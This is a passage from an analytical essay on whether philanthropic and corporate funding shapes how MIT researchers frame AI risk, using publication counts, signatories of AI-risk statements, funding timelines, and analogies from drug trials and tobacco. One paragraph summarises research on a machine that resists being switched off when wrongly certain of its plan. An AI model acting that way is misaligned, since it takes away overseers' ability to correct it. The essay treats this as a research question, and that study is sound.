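Safety and reliability made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%). But the companies concentrated on alignment (here, further training that makes a model behave as intended) and on testing models, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias was far more prominent at the universities. The paper's introduction says that only academics now pay attention to ethics and bias, but its detailed findings don't support a claim that strong.

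Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with particular risks and uses. Dividing their counts by each side's total output gives the number of papers per 1,000:

| Subject | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Medicine | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| False statements and coding errors | 7.8 | 15.7 |

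The companies wrote about errors twice as often as the universities, and about misinformation roughly a third as often. This fits the idea that companies prefer the trustworthy-AI framing, since false answers and broken code put off paying customers. The counts are small, though, with 24 company papers on errors and eight on misinformation.

The study compares papers by where their authors work, not by who funded them. The paper on overconfident models would count as university research if all its authors were at MIT, even though the Watson lab helped fund it. IBM is not among the five companies in the study. The keyword counts also combine all six universities, so they can't show whether MIT differs from the others.

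Strauss and colleagues write that the companies now give more consideration to existential risks from models that act on their own, a finding that doesn't fit the simple rule about company money. They attribute the companies' priorities partly to commercial incentives and partly to existential-risk philosophy, but they don't test either explanation. If they are right, "company" is too broad a category for predicting framings, since the prediction for OpenAI would differ from the one for IBM.

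Strauss and colleagues thank the Omidyar Network, among other funders, and argue that researchers neglect the harms of AI systems already in use. The network also supported the Media Lab's work on such harms. Adding this paper to the group table as another match between sponsor and framing would mean choosing a case because it matches.

### Professors who signed statements on AI risk

Signed statements make it possible to start with people's views and then look for the money. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, is a single sentence that puts extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. Eight MIT professors are on the list:

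| Professor | Field or department | Catastrophic-risk funding for work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark | Physics and AI | Yes |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Computer science | Yes |
| Phillip Isola | Electrical engineering and computer science | None known |
| Pattie Maes | Media Lab | None known |
| Sinan Aral | Management | None known |
| Kevin Esvelt | Biology | None known |
| Eric Alm | Biological engineering | None known |
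| Ju Li | Nuclear and materials science | None known |

Six of the eight therefore have no known funding of this kind, though some may have received private gifts or money through intermediaries. Esvelt studies engineered pandemics, a danger that also concerns some of the same philanthropies, so including their biology grants might change the count.

The link looks stronger when we start with who had funding rather than who signed. Three MIT professors, Tegmark, Hadfield-Menell and Madry, are known to have had catastrophic-risk funding for their groups. Tegmark and Hadfield-Menell signed. (Thompson, who is a research scientist and not a professor, did not.) Only six of MIT's other professors signed, which is less than 1% of a faculty of roughly 1,000. Professors with the funding were therefore far more likely to sign, even though most signers lack it.

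Comparing the professors who have catastrophic-risk funding with the whole faculty is unfair because most MIT professors don't study AI and many may never have seen the statement. Abdalla and Abdalla counted 40 MIT computer science professors who worked on AI in about 2020. Isola seems to be the only signer from that department without known catastrophic-risk funding. The signing rate is still higher among the professors with funding, but it depends on the choices of three people.

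Four other signatories gave MIT as their affiliation, including David Martinez, a fellow at Lincoln Laboratory. Two IBM employees also signed. Evidently, people can work for an institution whose research mostly uses the trustworthy-AI framing and still take extinction seriously.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a more demanding statement, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names two MIT professors among the signatories, the physicist Frank Wilczek and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Hardin also quotes Tegmark supporting the statement as the institute's president. More MIT professors may have signed, because the announcement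 names only some of the signatories.

Neither Wilczek nor Acemoglu has any known catastrophic-risk funding for work on AI. Together with the 2023 signers, they make ten professors, eight of whom have no known funding of this kind.

The second statement is also weaker evidence of an existential-risk framing, even though its demands are stronger. Its introduction mentions possible extinction, but also people losing their economic role, freedom and dignity, so someone worried mainly about jobs could readily sign it. In July 2026 Acemoglu supported another statement, this time with fellow economists, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) quotes his hope that AI can "work for the benefit of workers and society". A coder might group Acemoglu with Tegmark on the basis of his 2025 signature alone, but would have no reason to do so from the later quotation alone.

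## Telling influence from selection

A professor who signs a statement about AI extinction risk while holding a grant from people who fear extinction may have been influenced by the funder, or may have had the same fear for years. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what the professor wrote before the grant and what similar researchers wrote without one.

### Four tests

The easiest test is to read what a researcher wrote before the first grant. The sponsor's view of AI risk should be missing from that early work if the money influenced the framing, but already present if the sponsor and researcher came together because they agreed.

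One can also follow a researcher's papers as a sponsor starts or stops paying, and see whether the framing changes afterwards.

Applicants the sponsor turned down are the closest thing to a control group, because they wanted the same money. If funding changes how researchers frame AI risk, funded and rejected applicants should frame it similarly when they apply and differently a few years later. If the sponsor picks researchers for their framing, the two groups should already differ when they apply.

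The last test compares papers that one researcher wrote for different sponsors. This removes differences between people, but researchers can have several interests and take each to a sponsor who shares it, as Ghassemi seems to do. The papers should therefore cover the same subject as far as possible.

| Evidence | Influence | Funder selection | Self-selection | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
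| Writing before the first grant | Sponsor's framing absent | Already present | Already present | Already present, also in unfunded colleagues with the same training |
| Funding starts or ends | Framing changes afterwards | No change | No change | No change unless the common factor changes too |
| Winners and rejected applicants | Alike at first, different later | Different from the start | Alike throughout | Alike if they share the same training |
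| One author and subject, two sponsors | Framing varies with the sponsor | Same framing | Same framing | Same framing |

Public records allow only the first test for more than one or two people at MIT. Rejected applications would be the most informative evidence, but sponsors rarely release them.

### What three researchers wrote before the money

| Researcher | Earlier writing | First known catastrophic-risk money for the MIT group |
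|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark | April 2014: superintelligence could be humanity's last achievement | 2023 |
| Neil Thompson | July 2020: deep learning needs too much computing | November 2020 |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | June and November 2016: machines that mistake people's goals or resist being switched off | 2022 |

The dates are clearest for Tegmark, whose public warnings about AI predate Tallinn's $1 million. In April 2014, when he was mainly a cosmologist, he published *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Tegmark returned to the subject in a popular book, *Life 3.0*, in 2017, and Tallinn's money came in 2023. An earlier private gift may have gone unrecorded, but it would reverse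 the order only if it came before April 2014.

Tegmark and Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014, so Tegmark was already working with his later donor at about the time he began to publish on AI risk. They may well have influenced each other in conversation as colleagues, but no grant to the MIT group had yet played a part.

Thompson was also working on his subject before the grant. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, which he and three colleagues posted in July 2020, warned that progress through ever larger computations would become economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable. Open Philanthropy made its first award that November. Four months is short enough that Thompson could have written the paper with an application in mind. But he had been writing about the economics of computing since at least 2018, so it is more likely that the philanthropy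 noticed his existing work and paid for more of it. His economic research still doesn't mention catastrophe, so his framing didn't move toward the sponsor's either.

The range of subjects in Thompson's group did change. The AI Risk Repository appeared in August 2024, almost four years after the first award and more than two years after Open Philanthropy gave Thompson $13.3 million, partly for hiring. Peter Slattery is its first author and Thompson is its last. The money may have brought the study of risk into FutureTech through the people it allowed Thompson to hire, without changing his own interests.

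Whether Hadfield-Menell's framing of AI risk came before his funding depends on which grant counts as his first. He was a doctoral student at Berkeley in June 2016 when he and his advisers published *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, on getting a robot to learn what a person wants. That November they published *The Off-Switch Game*, on when a machine would let a person turn it off. Suppose the machine's plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the person. Going ahead regardless is worth 0 on average, but letting a person who knows the true value stop the bad plan is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. A machine that is wrongly certain the plan is worth +10 has no such incentive to let the person decide. The danger of a machine that won't accept correction is close to the existential-risk framing, and Hadfield-Menell described it about six years before his first known award at MIT.

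But Hadfield-Menell's training had already connected him to the same donors. One of his advisers, Russell, received a grant from the Future of Life Institute in 2015. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave more than $5 million to start Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Hadfield-Menell worked. If the relevant funding is what supported his doctoral training, it arrived at almost the same time as the framing, so we can't tell from the dates whether the money influenced his views or went to people who already held them. The order is clearer for Russell, who co-wrote the 2014 article with Tegmark the year before his grant.

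The dates favor selection over influence for Tegmark, and for Hadfield-Menell's funding at MIT. They are much weaker evidence about everyone else in the groups. At MIT's minimum stipend, Tallinn's $1 million would support one doctoral student for about 19 years, before tuition and overhead. Someone who joined Tegmark's group in 2024 with no opinion about superintelligence might have formed one by 2026, and Tegmark's 2014 article can't show whether that happened.

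New students may also be concerned about AI risk before they arrive. Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) describes campus clubs that teach students machine learning and help them find jobs at AI start-ups and safety nonprofits. A member of such a club who joins a philanthropically funded group is a case of selection. Applying the first test to students would require something each of them wrote before joining, such as their graduate school application statement.

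### How selection can change a field

The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner showed in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) that a sponsor can bias a whole field without changing any scientist's mind. Their historical example is a group of heart drugs. Companies supported researchers who measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which the drugs did. A large trial later counted deaths among heart-attack patients. Of the 755 who took one of two such drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

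Their model works roughly as follows:

1. Scientists choose between two treatments, and each tests the one that currently seems better.
2. They see their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with, and revise their estimates.
3. They use different methods, some of which make the company's treatment look better than it is.
4. The company gives money to scientists whose methods favor its treatment. They run more experiments but don't change their methods.
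5. From time to time a scientist leaves, and the newcomer tends to take up the method of someone productive.

A simplified run with invented numbers, which leaves out the learning in the first two steps, shows why this matters. Take 100 laboratories, of which 50 count irregular heartbeats and 50 count deaths. A new drug appears to succeed in 60% of patients by the heartbeat method and in 30% by the other. An older drug succeeds in 50% by either method. Company money lets each heartbeat laboratory run three times as many experiments as a laboratory that counts deaths, and each new generation adopts methods in proportion to the experiments done with them. If s is the share of laboratories using the heartbeat method, the share in the next generation is

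3s ÷ (3s + 1 − s)

| | Heartbeat laboratories | Share of experiments | Average success reported for the new drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the company's money | 50 of 100 | 50% | 45% |
| First generation with money | 50 of 100 | 75% | 52.5% |
| Second generation | 75 of 100 | 90% | 57% |
| Third generation | 90 of 100 | 96% | 59% |

Before the funding arrives, the published average correctly puts the new drug below the old one. Once the funding arrives, the average immediately rises above 50%, though every laboratory still uses the same method and reports honestly. By the third generation, only ten laboratories still count deaths. Interviewing the scientists about their integrity would not reveal a problem.

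Holman and Bruner also warn that an independent funder can make things worse if it rewards productive scientists, because the company's money is one reason they are productive.

Some of these assumptions fit MIT well. Its researchers differ in how they frame AI risk, and sponsors can see this in their papers. Tallinn knew Tegmark's views before giving the money, and the Future of Life Institute's fellowship admits only projects that serve its idea of existential safety. Extra money also buys extra research, at least when the sum is large. Open Philanthropy's 2022 award to Thompson was 24 times its first, but the Watson lab averaged less than $81,000 per investigator, which would not have tripled many groups' output.

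The assumption about newcomers is more doubtful. MIT recruits professors from all over the world and replaces them slowly, so a productive group's students don't automatically get its professor's post. Many go to companies, so their framing may spread further outside MIT than within it.

The model also has one company, whereas MIT has several sponsors with different interests. If a philanthropy enlarges one group and IBM another, neither framing has to take over, though research that appeals to no sponsor could still shrink. A large enough trial can eventually reveal the true success rate of a drug in the model, but no trial can settle whether extinction or discrimination is "the main danger". Selection could therefore go uncorrected for longer with framings.

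### Paying scientists to change direction

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much a sponsor would have to pay to persuade biomedical scientists to work on a different subject. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes sets money aside for particular subjects and invites applications. Myers compared the wording of these invitations with scientists' earlier publications to see how far each scientist would have to move from their previous work, and then looked at who applied. The model also accounts for competition, since a scientist may not apply for a large award if many others are likely to want it.

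Persuading a scientist to move one standard deviation further from earlier work took about four times as much funding. The working paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the increase as $1 million a year. These figures imply initial funding of about $333,000 a year.

One standard deviation is a fairly short distance. In an online appendix, Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine on rhesus monkeys. A close next project would test a dengue vaccine on the same species. A project one standard deviation further away would test a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, still on rhesus monkeys.

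Similarity also influenced scientists' decisions to apply much more than money did. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. This is direct evidence of self-selection, because scientists decided whether to apply before anyone reviewed their proposals.

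The changes that funding did produce may not have lasted. ACSH, an advocacy group for science and health, reports in its summary of the working paper that many researchers returned to their main interests when the award ended. The summary is not entirely reliable, since it puts the premium for changing course at 65%, which is too low for an extra $1 million a year on top of awards of $2–3 million over four years. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) also cites Myers and two later studies to support the claim that targeted funding can temporarily draw researchers away from familiar subjects.

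Strong enough pressure can change what scientists study, even without a grant. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026), which draws on millions of funding and publication records, reports that scientists changed topics in response to US-China tensions. It mentions the MIT professor Gang Chen, who moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Federal prosecutors had charged Chen in 2021 over his ties to China and dropped the case a year later, which is far more pressure than most sponsors could apply.

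Myers measured changes of topic, and changing a framing may take far less money. A virologist who switches diseases may need new equipment and years of reading, while an engineer who wants to present a robustness test as protection against rogue AI needs only a new opening paragraph. So the $1 million a year figure can't be used to estimate what it would take to change how someone describes the same work. But a researcher who has thought for a decade about which danger is worst may refuse to reframe their work for any amount of money. The finding applies best to the choice of research question, and suggests that small grants are very unlikely to redirect a professor's research.

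### When federal money falls

A funding cut unrelated to the researcher tests influence better than a new grant does. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), Babina, He and colleagues looked for temporary falls of at least 40% in federal funding for narrow fields of research. They followed about 18,000 people at 22 universities, not including MIT, from 2001 to 2017, and compared those already working in an affected field with those whose fields never had such a cut.

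| Outcome after a cut | Change |
|---|---|
| Researcher's total funding | Down 14% |
| Private funding, in fields that have any | Up 29% |
| Publications | Down about 15% |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | Roughly doubled |
| Chance of founding a high-tech start-up | Down by about 80% of the average |

The two groups had followed similar trends before the cuts. The changes came from researchers who had no recent award and so needed new money soonest, as one would expect if funding was the cause. The lost publications tended to report more basic research and be cited more often, while the extra patents were of lower quality.

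This is good evidence that a change of sponsor changes what the same people produce. Babina and colleagues think the contracts are the main reason. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish or start a company, but private sponsors want rights to the results. When a private firm ended up owning a patent, that firm had funded the research over 40% of the time, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance.

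None of this requires a change of opinion. A chemist can patent a compound for a company and still hold the same views about which problems in chemistry matter. The study counts patents and publications but doesn't examine what the publications say. It takes the publications from PubMed, a biomedical database that omits most AI conference papers. For MIT, the study supports the prediction that a group moving from federal to company money will do more work that the company can use, but not that the group will stop mentioning discrimination.

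The recent federal cuts at MIT would be a poor basis for repeating the study because they were not random. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began ending grants for research on misinformation, diversity and other subjects. A professor may have lost a grant *because of* framing AI risk as near-term harm, so comparing professors who lost grants with colleagues who kept theirs would confuse cause and effect. Cuts to a whole program, made regardless of its subject, would be safer to use.

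### Drug trials and their conclusions

Drug research provides the largest body of evidence on how sponsorship relates to published conclusions. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored drug and device studies with other studies.

Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of 100 independent studies favored a product, we would expect about 67 of 100 company studies to do so. The usual signs of poor method don't explain the gap, because the company studies did about as well as the others on most of them and better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment).

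Conclusions agreed with a study's own results less often when a company had paid for the study, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). This finding is the most relevant to framing, but it comes from only six of the papers. If 90 of 100 independently funded studies had conclusions that matched their results, about 75 of 100 company-funded ones would. The difference is in how researchers described their results, so it can't come only from companies choosing to test drugs that work.

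The pattern could still come from selection. A company may choose investigators who tend to be optimistic, or write much of the paper itself. The review compares studies by different people and doesn't follow any of them from one sponsor to another.

The comparison with AI is also limited. A reader can check whether a drug trial's conclusion goes beyond its results, but a framing is a judgement about which danger deserves attention, and it can't be proved wrong by the data in a paper. If philanthropically funded papers mention loss of control more often than IBM-funded papers do, that doesn't show which group is slanted. The drug evidence applies better to research that tests a company's AI system, such as a comparison between IBM's Granite and a competitor's model.

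### The argument from tobacco

Abdalla and Abdalla use the tobacco industry's history to argue that company money influences academics even when nobody asks them to change a finding. In 1954 American tobacco companies published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who protect public health. They set up a research council, which by 1986 had spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers.

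Most of the tobacco industry's research money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers, who usually made the decisions, refused proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They preferred basic research on cancer, or studies that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping birds as pets. The industry could then show jurors a list of the universities it had supported.

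Abdalla and Abdalla identify four purposes behind this spending: to appear responsible, to influence universities' decisions, to influence scientists' questions and plans, and to find sympathetic academics. They argue that technology companies' money can serve the same purposes. Professors need grants, so they have a reason to adapt their proposals to what companies like, even if nobody at those companies intends to manipulate them. Google has used similar reasoning to question the work of a campaign group that criticized it, because Google's rival Oracle had paid for the work.

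Historians know what the tobacco companies wanted because lawsuits forced the companies to release internal documents. No comparable collection exists for technology companies, so Abdalla and Abdalla make no claim about intent. They also concede that the technology industry, unlike tobacco, has probably done more good than harm, and that its harms are harder to demonstrate than a death from cancer. They chose to compare the two industries partly because readers already distrust tobacco money.

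The tobacco example mostly describes funder selection. The Council for Tobacco Research's lawyers didn't need to persuade a biologist that smoking was safe. They could pay a biologist who was already interested in the basic mechanisms of cancer and decline to fund one who studied smoking. One of the best-documented abuses of research funding in modern science could therefore have happened much as in Holman and Bruner's model. This makes selection look more dangerous, but it weakens the inference that company funding has changed MIT professors' views.

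The leaked Google documents that Abdalla and Abdalla cite are better evidence of influence, since they show that the company told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". But those scientists were employees, whereas a professor at MIT has tenure, other possible sponsors and, under MIT's policy, the right to publish.

### How philanthropy built a field

Philanthropies may have more opportunity than companies to influence people, because AI safety was a small field when they began to fund it. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes how people interested in effective altruism and existential risk formed a community with its own way of producing knowledge. The community grew through web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

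Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary student who wants to study the ethics of computing. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI), takes a job at a company that builds language models, and only later realises how much one community has shaped these choices. In 2022 a fund backed by FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, added a lot of money to such activities. The fund closed when FTX went bankrupt that year, but the community survived.

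If this account is right, a study that begins with the first research grant will miss earlier influence. A donor may fund a student's reading group one year and a prize the next, so that the student has already adopted the donor's framing when applying for a fellowship. The fellowship then looks like pure selection, even though the same donor's money helped shape the applicant's views. Open Philanthropy's grant for courses at MIT could have worked this way.

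However, the study describes a community without comparing its members to similar students who never joined. Some people who came to the reading groups must already have been worried, and might have ended up in the same jobs without the groups. The community also dates from the early 2000s, before most of the funding arrived. Ahmed has since interviewed people about the field and presented preliminary findings at UC Santa Cruz (2025). Interviews could help to establish what came first, although people often misremember their past views as matching their current ones.

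The case for selection rests on cost as well as dates. If a sponsor would have to pay a scientist an extra $1 million a year to change direction slightly, it makes sense to look for someone already working in that direction who can be funded at the normal price. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* similarly recommends that governments promote a subject by giving resources to researchers who already work on it. The openings of Madry's papers hardly varied with their sponsors, which also suggests that established researchers don't adjust their language for each grant.

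That argument holds only when enough people already agree with the sponsor. Twenty years ago very few computer scientists wrote about losing control of AI, so philanthropies that wanted more of this research had to help bring new researchers into the field. Interesting a 20-year-old who has no laboratory, reputation or settled opinion presumably costs much less than redirecting a virologist. Donors may therefore influence some students and later select among the professors they become.

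### A study that could decide it at MIT

The Watson lab's old applications are the most promising data at MIT, because the lab ranked them and turned down more than 200. Proposals just above and just below the funding line should be of similar quality, so which side they fell on was partly luck. A study could use them as follows:

1. MIT and IBM give the rankings to an independent researcher, who agrees not to publish the names or the proposals.
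2. The researcher picks winners and rejected applicants near the line, and matches them with MIT professors in the same departments who never applied.
3. For each person, assistants collect about five papers from before the decision and five from at least two years after it. They hide who wrote each paper and who paid for it.
4. Two coders who don't know the outcome classify the framing of every paper.
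5. The researcher records each person's other funding, including company money that rejected applicants found elsewhere.

If the lab influenced its researchers, winners should move toward the trustworthy-AI framing after the decision and rejected applicants should not. If the funder selected researchers who already favored that framing, the two groups would differ before the decision, with the clearest difference between applicants far above and far below the funding cutoff. If applicants as a whole already differed from professors who never applied, self-selection or a common cause would be more likely. Comparing people who trained in the same field would help separate those two explanations.

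How many people would this take? For two groups of equal size, a standard formula gives

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of winners and rejected applicants who mainly use the trustworthy-AI framing after the decision. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false positive. If the shares are 60% and 40%, n is about 95. If earlier and later framing have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for each person's earlier framing multiplies n by 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, reducing it to about 48.

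With 48 winners, 48 rejected applicants and 48 professors who never applied, the study needs about 150 researchers and 1,500 papers. If two coders each spend ten minutes on every paper, the coding will take about 500 hours in total, which a few graduate students could manage. The main uncertainty is whether 96 different applicants were close enough to the funding cutoff, since some professors submitted several proposals. The study would not be large enough to detect a smaller effect, because detecting a difference between 55% and 45% would take about 200 people per group even after the adjustment.

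The same study could follow students who joined the groups after the decision, comparing how they described AI risk in their application statements with how they described it later in their papers. Because students in one group influence each other, five from the same group provide less information than five from different groups, so the number of groups matters more than the number of students.

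Only three MIT professors are known to have received catastrophic-risk philanthropy for their groups, which is too few for a study of MIT alone. A study would have to pool applicants from many universities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would be a good source because its recommenders' estimates for each applicant could be used to identify those who narrowly missed funding.

A sponsor could also make future comparisons more reliable by drawing lots among proposals that its reviewers can't rank, as the Swiss National Science Foundation already does. Any differences between winners and losers before the award would then be due to chance, and the study would no longer have to assume that luck decided who fell just below the funding cutoff.
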